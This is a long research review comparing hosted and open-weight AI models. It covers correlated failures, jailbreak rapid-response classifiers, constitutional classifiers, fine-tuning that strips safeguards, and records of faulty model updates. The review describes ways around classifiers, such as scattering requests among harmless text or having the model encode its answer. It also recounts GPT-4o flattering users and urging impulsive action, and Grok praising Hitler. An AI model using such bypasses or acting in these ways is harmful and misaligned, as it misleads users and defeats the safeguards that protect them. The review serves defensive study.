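A second model protects people from the first one's mistakes only if it makes different ones. The objection to hosted-only release assumes that models from different developers usually make different mistakes, so a more varied supply would fail together less often. Researchers have been testing that assumption since at least 2022, and most have found more shared failure than independent models would produce. They disagree about how to calculate that baseline, and the choice of method greatly affects how large the problem looks.

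### Failing the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied what they call outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. To measure it, they divide the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose two lenders' systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If the errors were independent, 1% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by both, so an actual share of 4% gives a measure of 4.

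They expected systems with common components to fail more of the same people. To test this, they used US census data and German credit records to train models to predict different facts about the same people, such as employment and health insurance. Models trained on the same examples generally shared more failures than models trained on separate examples from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. Building on a shared pretrained model had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, models built on CLIP, a widely used image model, shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

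*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) analyzes an audit of nine commercial systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Three of the systems read emotions in faces, three recognized spoken commands, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative. The audit covered eleven datasets and the years 2020 to 2022. In every dataset, all three competing systems failed on the same item more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On one set of voice recordings, for example, the three had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% expected if their errors were independent.

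The share of items that all three systems failed on was often about half the error rate of the best system. If the best system failed, a user therefore had roughly an even chance of seeing the other two fail as well.

Updates did little for people whom every system failed. When a system improved, items that both its rivals also got wrong made up about 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. For each of the 303 errors that Amazon's text system corrected on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, at least one rival had already got the item right. Those corrections helped Amazon's customers but not people whom the whole market was failing, which is a problem for anyone who measures safety by counting patches.

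Human experts share failures too. Stanford HAI's account of the same research, *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), describes a comparison of three models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Toups and colleagues found that the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than the models' did. But only the models' results coincided more on darker skin than on lighter skin.

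### Giving the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test on language models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. They left out the other questions because two accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Actual agreement |
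|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (Hugging Face) | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

The chance rate is lower on the second leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options instead of four. Every pair of models on that leaderboard agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

Common origins explained part of this. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more often. The regression implies that when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm. Sharing a company added only 2.2 points on Helm. The Helm results, at least, suggest that buying from two leading companies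 provides less variety than buying from one leading company and one weaker one.

A model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A customer who bought both for safety might have gained little, because the two could be nearly the same model.

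The team also simulated hiring, using 20 models to score 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms picked at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, the same 75% would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but variety clearly helped, although the rate stayed well above the 0.3% expected if the firms chose independently. Using different models made much more difference than using models from different companies.

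In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill. Hiring by a single shared model was the worst of the AI methods at placing the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. The best method was for each firm to use one of the newest models. These resembled one another more than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better under the single model, because those it favoured had several offers to choose from.

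### Shared flaws or hard questions

Random choice among the wrong answers is a weak baseline. If a question has one tempting wrong option, two models with nothing in common may both choose it. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect, since accurate models would agree on an answer that was right but marked wrong.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much this matters. Nikhil Garg had worked on the leaderboard study and Manish Raghavan on the theory of shared hiring algorithms, so the challenge comes from within the field. The paper reanalyses the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. It treats every answer option as a separate item, which lets the method account for tempting wrong options. Most of the excess correlations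 then shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models they went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

That result doesn't establish that the models fail independently, because the method learns which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost uncorrelated when analysed alone but became visibly correlated as the team added other companies' models for comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of shared failure look like independence. They conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether its models share flaws. They do find what they take as evidence of some real monoculture on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where models clustered more by who had made them than by which subjects they were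 good at.

If three models miss the same diagnosis, the patient gets no correct answer from any of them, whether the models share a blind spot or the case is simply hard. The reason matters more when choosing a remedy. A model with different training might not have the shared blind spot, but only a better model will help with a hard case. In both situations, adding another typical provider protects the patient less than it would if the models failed independently.

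In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether customers could at least choose models that fail differently. Their baseline partly meets the objection about tempting answers, because they estimated chance agreement for each pair from how often the other 36 models in the sample made the same mistake on the same questions. They measured how different two models were by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts with standard file-compression software. If the answers compress better together than separately, they share some structure. They then adjusted this measure to remove whatever could be explained by the length of the answers and the characters in them.

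Pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers in all ten benchmark families, though the correlation was modest, averaging −0.22. Differences in what the answers meant had no such effect once this measure was held constant. From 501,942 possible groups of five models, Tieman and Markou picked the 200 most varied and let each group decide by majority vote. These groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. A careful buyer can therefore get some independence, but the gain is small even when choosing the most varied groups out of half a million.

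Another way around the baseline problem is to compare models with people. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 Americans to name things such as a city, a colour or a disease. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had a reason to match an unseen partner or to differ from them. The table gives the percentage of pairs that chose the same answer.

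| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Different models' answers were much less alike than those from copies of one model, but still more alike than people's. None of these answers was a mistake, so the experiment measures a tendency to converge rather than to fail. Instructions could also change that tendency. When Ballestero and colleagues told models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, different models agreed only 3% of the time.

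### Forecasts and trades

If the errors of N forecasters have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single model, which was right 70.2% of the time.

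Different companies' models also make similar forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures overstate the models' shared flaws, because an error here is the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which is the same for every forecaster. Three forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if nobody could have done better.

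Ross, So and colleagues (2026) subtracted this kind of unavoidable agreement in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. Seven models each decided how much of an asset to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. Any sensible trader buys when the price is below the asset's true value, so the researchers removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and value. They then checked whether what remained was correlated across models.

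The models' behavior was correlated, and more strongly among capable models. Across the 21 pairs, the two models' average score on a general reasoning test was a strong predictor of their correlation, while having the same provider was not a significant one. Two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company. The capability result fits what Kim's team saw on the leaderboards, but the provider result is less certain. The 21 pairs come from seven models, and the paper lists eight, two from each of four companies. Any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, so a provider effect would have to be very large to be detected.

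The correlation limits how much anyone can gain by averaging. If σ² is the variance of one model's leftover behaviour and ρ is the average correlation, the variance of the average of N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues put the variance at 0.021 for one model and the floor at 0.010. Averaging any number of such models would therefore reduce the variance by at most about half, the same reduction as averaging two independent models.

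They also ran whole markets, each with one kind of AI model trading alongside participants who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of AI traders rose. The team then used a stream of false comments to tell every AI trader that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times those of the random traders. Since each market contained only one model, this does not show a mixed population failing together. But all three models tested were misled by the same false comments, which suggests that mixing them would have given little protection. The fault was also in the comments rather than the models, so it is unclear what a provider would have patched.

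### Systemic adversarial robustness

The failures described so far were accidental or came from bad information. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a measure, systemic adversarial robustness, for deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool.

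If a pool has ten models and the target is 80%, the attacker has to compromise at least eight. If one attack works on five models and another works on three of the rest, two attacks are enough, and the robustness is 2/10, or 0.2. If every attack works on only one model, the attacker needs eight attacks, and the robustness is 0.8. If no set of attacks can reach the target, the robustness is 1. An attacker can defeat eight models in either pool, so testing the models one at a time might not reveal the difference. But blocking a single attack could protect five models in the first pool and only one in the second.

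To test the effect of distillation, the team trained two pools of open-weight models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then on those of Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to compromise every model in the pool.

| Pool | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
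| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Relative to its size, the pool of models from five developers was at first harder to break than the less varied pool, with a robustness of 0.68 against 0.54. After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, both pools scored 0.51, so for these models, sharing one teacher model was enough to cancel the advantage of having five developers.

Some of the decline may have come from further training that weakened each model's own safeguards, not from the models becoming more alike. In another pool, of ten small models, the models' average individual resistance to attack fell by 5.3%, while systemic robustness at a target of 85% fell by 15.0%, so individual weakening probably does not explain the whole decline. A simpler experiment supports this conclusion. When the team trained 20 classifiers of handwritten digits on one teacher's labels, it took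 fewer attacks to defeat most of them, although each classifier was about as hard to fool as before.

### From benchmarks to use

A benchmark usually tests a model on its own, but the public uses a product that adds instructions and safety classifiers. If two companies' models have the same weakness, one company's filters may catch it while the other's miss it. Benchmarks also count every question equally, regardless of how many people ask it or what they do with the answer. The 2023 study covered commercial systems, but Connor Toups told Stanford HAI that the team did not know where customers had deployed them or whom the failures affected.

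A larger gap is timing, because the experiments look at wrong answers that models have shared since their release, while the objection is mainly about sudden failures. A faulty update normally affects only the company that sends it out, so rival providers may be much more independent in that respect than their exam answers suggest. A benchmark also can't show whether two services will go down together because they rent computers from the same cloud.

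The age of the models probably biases the results in the other direction. The leaderboard study dates from 2025, and the most capable model on the traders' list was Claude Sonnet 4.6. If correlation increases with capability, current frontier models may be more alike than the models tested.

Even with those reservations, the experiments are some evidence that adding providers would reduce shared failures less than proportionately. Splitting the market among more companies would limit the reach of each company's own mistakes, but it would do much less about mistakes that come from shared data and teacher models or from hard questions. The share of flaws common to all models, called c in the earlier calculation, is therefore unlikely to be close to zero. In that calculation, common flaws strengthened the case for a host that patches quickly.

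But the results also give less reason to rely on the usual safeguard for hosted models, which is to keep a rival's model as a fallback. A hospital that does this will probably benefit during an outage. If it switches because the first model has started giving bad advice, though, the second may give the same advice. Agreement between the two would be weak evidence that the advice is sound.

Distillation can pass a hosted model's weaknesses to an open-weight model trained on its outputs. The host may later find one of these weaknesses and fix it for all its customers within the hour, but the fix will not reach downloaded copies of the open-weight model. Someone would have to find the weakness in that model separately.

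Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured how alike the students became but did not trace a particular weakness from teacher to student, so their results make this kind of inheritance plausible but do not demonstrate it. They also cite evidence that distillation can pass on traits that are not visible in the training data, in which case even a careful developer could not simply filter them out. Critics of hosting can no longer assume that an open-weight model is an independent alternative to the hosted one it learned from, and supporters cannot count on a central repair to reach every model with the flaw. Keeping the weights private would not prevent inheritance, because distillation needs only the model's answers, which the US government already accuses Chinese companies of collecting on an industrial scale.

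## Experiments on how well hosted and downloadable models can be repaired

When ordinary software has a security hole, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A language model's behaviour instead comes from billions of weights acting together, and nobody knows how to find and delete only the ones that let it answer a dangerous question. "Patching" a model can therefore mean several different things.

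Suppose users discover that a model will explain how to make a chemical weapon if they write the request in a cipher. The provider can train a classifier to recognize that cipher, but a different cipher may still work. More ambitiously, the provider can train the classifier to recognize any request for help with chemical weapons, however it is worded. The model can still give the instructions, though, so the protection fails whenever someone fools or removes the classifier. The most thorough patch would remove that ability, so that the model could not give the instructions even if every filter failed.

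Developers have had little success removing abilities from a finished model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, describes safety training as often a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without removing it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, likewise say that removing an ability a model already has is extremely hard, because models are not organized in a way that lets anyone cut one out. A host can manage with wrappers and filters because its users have no access to the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the wrapper.

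### Blocking a reported technique

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on fast patching. Their paper, *Rapid Response*, proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly instead of relying on finding a defence that no jailbreak can beat. They tried six known jailbreak techniques on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, each guarded by a classifier that read incoming requests. They gave the classifier one successful example of each technique, had another AI model write about a thousand imitations for each, and retrained the classifier on those imitations.

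Afterwards, attacks using the same techniques succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using new variants, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was about 1.3% when the classifier trained on the imitations too, compared with 12% when it trained only on the original examples. A cruder defence that searched requests for telltale text patterns also worked well against the original techniques but lost much more of its effect against the variants.

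The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. This result makes the classifier look somewhat better than it is, because Peng and colleagues set its threshold to keep refusals steady and took the harmless requests for both training and testing from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations.

Every variant in the experiment used a technique that the classifier had already seen, so the 93.6% is evidence that a patch also works against close variants of an attack, but not that it works against unrelated ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that existing classifiers such as LlamaGuard blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind missing from their training. The system it proposes flags unfamiliar requests and learns from them. It blocked all the test attacks after a median of two updates, but a classifier of this sort can learn from an attack only after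 someone has tried it.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach in commercial use. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, sells a classifier that screens requests and answers for other companies' AI systems. When its staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples. AI models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system concentrates on those the current classifier gets wrong. An updated classifier is ready in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In the two months after April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

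Some of those threats were new techniques for making familiar requests. Others were ordinary-looking requests on a subject that nobody had trained the classifier to block. A bank, for example, noticed that it was letting through requests for help with gambling. Gaps like this are harder to spot because nothing in the wording resembles an attack. Sangfor's system searches for conversations unlike its training data, but it passes them to staff only in groups of at least 30. Repair also begins only after staff have confirmed the threat, so the 16 to 24 hours seems to exclude the time taken to detect it. Ming and colleagues have shortened repair a good deal, but they may not have shortened detection much.

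### Blocking a class of requests

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried to prepare for new techniques by teaching classifiers which subjects to block. They started with a "constitution", a list of what a model may and may not discuss. For instance, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. An AI model generated thousands of examples of both allowed and forbidden content, then translated, reworded and disguised them. The researchers trained two classifiers on the results. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer while the model is writing it and can stop it partway. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and generate new examples.

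To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, but none described a jailbreak that got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a commercial product.

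A later version was far more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%, even though the attacks used disguises that the researchers had left out of its training. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This is much better evidence of protection against new techniques than the 2024 experiment. The classifiers probably worked on new disguises because they had learned to recognize the forbidden subject, not just particular attacks.

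The best safety result and the lowest refusal rate come from different systems. The bounty hunters spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, which refused nearly half of all traffic. They never attacked the version with few refusals, which covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues also found that this version's extra refusals were more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so they mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask such questions.

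Further testing found two general ways around classifiers of this design, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Attackers could scatter a forbidden request among harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had seen the question. The second method worked because the classifier that checked answers was not given the questions. Retraining the same classifier on more examples might not have solved this, so the team redesigned it to check the question and answer together. They then reduced the compute needed by having a very small classifier screen everything and pass suspicious cases to a larger one. In the final version, the small classifier is a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity, which takes almost no compute.

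| System | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost of safeguards (previous design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Adds a smaller classifier that screens first | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

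A serious weakness here means an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the production version, and none found a way to get answers to all eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

The savings in computing are large and convincing. The gain in safety is less certain because the counts are so small. If the production version were as weak as the previous design, attackers would find an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties between rounds. Cunningham and colleagues add that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, with substantial effort and automated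 tools. Rathi, who also works at Anthropic, and Radford are blunter about classifiers in general, and write that even these defences fail against jailbreaks that take few resources to find.

The experiments therefore support the claim that a host can repair its defences quickly and at low cost, and that a good repair stops many attacks its makers had not seen, but they don't show that any of these repairs is final.

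### Stripping safeguards from downloaded models

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out its classifiers, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. Attackers usually target that protection with fine-tuning. They show the model batches of examples of the forbidden behaviour and adjust the weights slightly after each batch. Each adjustment counts as one step.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, searching through 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. To exclude attacks that just broke the model, they counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at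 least one attack. The 21 models had no more than about 8 billion weights each, but preliminary tests on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results.

Five of the models had extra training meant to resist attack. The most effective defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated tampering. It lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% without the defence. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three other models or model versions, and none withstood a full-strength attack. Some helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and very little harmful data. After careful tuning, one defence cut the harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07.

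In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues note that papers on new tamper-resistance defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile fine-tuning examples. When other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. This difference is a good reason to discount any tamper-resistance result that only its authors have checked.

Safeguards can also disappear by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. A business that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its paperwork may weaken the model's safeguards without knowing it. The same can happen when a host lets customers fine-tune its models, and researchers have got harmful training data past the checks on such services. The host does, however, keep control of the customized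 model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Since an ability is so hard to remove, some researchers have tried to stop models from acquiring it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed material related to biological threats from the text used to train a model. (The lead author is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien of *Deployment corrections*.) Their filter first looked for documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms. In the more selective version, a small classifier then sorted those documents into ones to keep and ones to discard. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

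The team trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous subjects and did about as well on everything else. They withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related scientific text, more than ten times as much as the team's comparison methods, which suppress knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other methods but did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

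Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The collection they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, though it contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. How much data a real attacker would need is unknown.

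More seriously, when the researchers gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models could use it as well as an unfiltered model could. A filtered model connected to a search engine might therefore recover much of what the filter had removed. Circuit-breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented models from using the abstracts this way, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

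Rathi and Radford filtered training data by hiding individual tokens from the training process instead of discarding whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Discarding whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power about thirtyfold. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than any in the experiment. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from fewer examples, will need more thorough filtering.

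Another limit of filtering, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that it works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so removing them leaves a gap, whereas a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request. Casper and colleagues add that it may be difficult to filter out harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to defending against hackers. They also cite a finding that one version of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss.

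Even where filtering works, the developer has to decide what to leave out before training begins. If a danger comes to light after release, filtering can't repair the copies already in circulation, and using it on a replacement means training a new model from the start. Filtering therefore reduces the advantage of hosting only for dangers that people can foresee, such as help with biological weapons. Hosts can use filtering too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a host could train a model without the dangerous material and then give only trusted users access to a database containing it.

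### Repairs by users and outsiders

Open weights make other kinds of repair easier. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Such researchers can examine its internal workings, try changes to its weights and publish what they learn.

An owner can also install a repair without replacing the model. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, designed a patch that a developer could send to customers. It is a short sequence of numbers that the customer's software places before each request. For one model with 7 billion weights, the patch was 0.003% of the model's size. To create it, the developer needs examples of a safer model's answers, which an API can provide. The patch reduced toxic language, gender bias and help with harmful requests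 to roughly the levels of safer models. Telling the model to give safe or unbiased answers achieved little.

Owners who do not want to wait for the developer could make such a patch themselves. Sangfor did something similar with its classifier, which it built from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3 and can retrain at any time. Customers of a hosted model can also put their own classifier around it, as Peng and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But they cannot correct the model's weights or keep an old version running after the host withdraws it.

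These repairs work only if the model's owner chooses to install them. A hospital can stop its own copy from giving bad advice about a drug, but someone who wants help with a weapon will not install a patch that makes the model refuse. Self-repair is therefore a reasonable answer to the complaint that owners of open-weight models are stuck with the models' faults, but it does not address the worry about misuse. It also takes skill, and most businesses, unlike Sangfor, have no team looking for new attacks. A careless repair could weaken other safeguards, as harmless fine-tuning did in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

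### What the experiments leave out

Real attackers have different incentives from bounty hunters. Anthropic's participants could collect payment as soon as their answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks. But participants usually learned which of their answers counted as successes, which an amateur trying to build a weapon could not easily judge. The tests used a chatbot and a fixed list of questions, so the results may not apply to models that search the web or operate other software. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers prepared the variants in advance. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a rapid defence works may be able to design jailbreaks that evade it.

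All the experiments on fast patching start after someone has an example of the attack. The provider may never get one if the person who finds a jailbreak tells nobody and uses it sparingly. Peng and colleagues assumed that a provider could recognize a harmful answer after sending it, and they expect rapid response to work best when most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning. They also consider it better suited to harm that takes many conversations than to cases where a single answer could do great damage. Supporters of hosted-only release worry most about the single-answer cases, where existing filters matter more than how quickly the provider can patch.

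None of the researchers measured how many owners of old copies hear about a patch and install it themselves. Arif and colleagues tested whether their patch works once it is installed. When a host changes its own classifier, users get the change automatically. The host can even put the new classifier in front of a pinned version of the model, which a correction to the weights would not reach.

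## How quickly faults in hosted models have been fixed

The experiments on fast patching all start after someone has found the fault. Companies' accounts of their own mistakes also cover the time before discovery, and the best of them give enough dates to divide exposure time into its stages.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the model behind ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

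OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored it for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's instructions, which quickly eased much of the problem. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. On Tuesday, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025), free users had the old version back but the company was still working on paid accounts. The first users to get the update were therefore exposed to the fault for about five days, including about three before OpenAI recognized it.

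The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write practice answers, scores them by several measures and adjusts the model to favour answers that score well. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

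OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to trust them over the experts.

Companies usually guard against bad updates by trying them on a few people first, but this can stop a fault only if the company measures something that the fault makes worse. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A flattering model does well on all of these, so a larger trial would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

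### Three faults in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers to write and edit software with Claude models. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the tool and in related products. Customers who used the same models directly through the API were unaffected.

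Anthropic made the first change deliberately. On 4 March it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because the tool sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, and the company restored the old one on 7 April. The delay was mainly in deciding to reverse the change, since Anthropic could have done so at any time and had the complaints for most of those 34 days.

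The second was a programming error. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce computation by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. But the tool deleted it again at every later step, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. The error got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, hid the error from the investigators, who needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

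Anthropic later asked two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when given enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This single example gives some reason to expect faster diagnosis as models improve.

The third change came on 16 April, when Anthropic told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25. Anthropic had tested the change for several weeks and had found no harm. During the investigation, staff ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time to see what each did. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the length limits on 20 April.

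A drop of that size is hard to notice in ordinary use. Suppose a model completes 80% of coding tasks and a change lowers that to 77%. A tester who gave separate sets of tasks to the two versions would need about 2,900 tasks in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A programmer who gives the model ten tasks a day is unlikely to be able to tell the change from bad luck. When Anthropic began investigating in early March, it too could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The three changes also affected different users at different times, which made them look like one vague decline. At least one of them was active on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April.

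### Grok's bad night and some slower cases

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began praising Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had restored old instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering.

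xAI's staff noticed the replies in the morning and switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., according to the full statement, which the website *groks instructies* reproduces. They then found the cause by experimenting with the instructions, deleted the offending set and tested Grok on the posts that had provoked it. The update was live for about 16 hours. xAI had tests for new versions of the model, but this fault came from other code that fed instructions to it.

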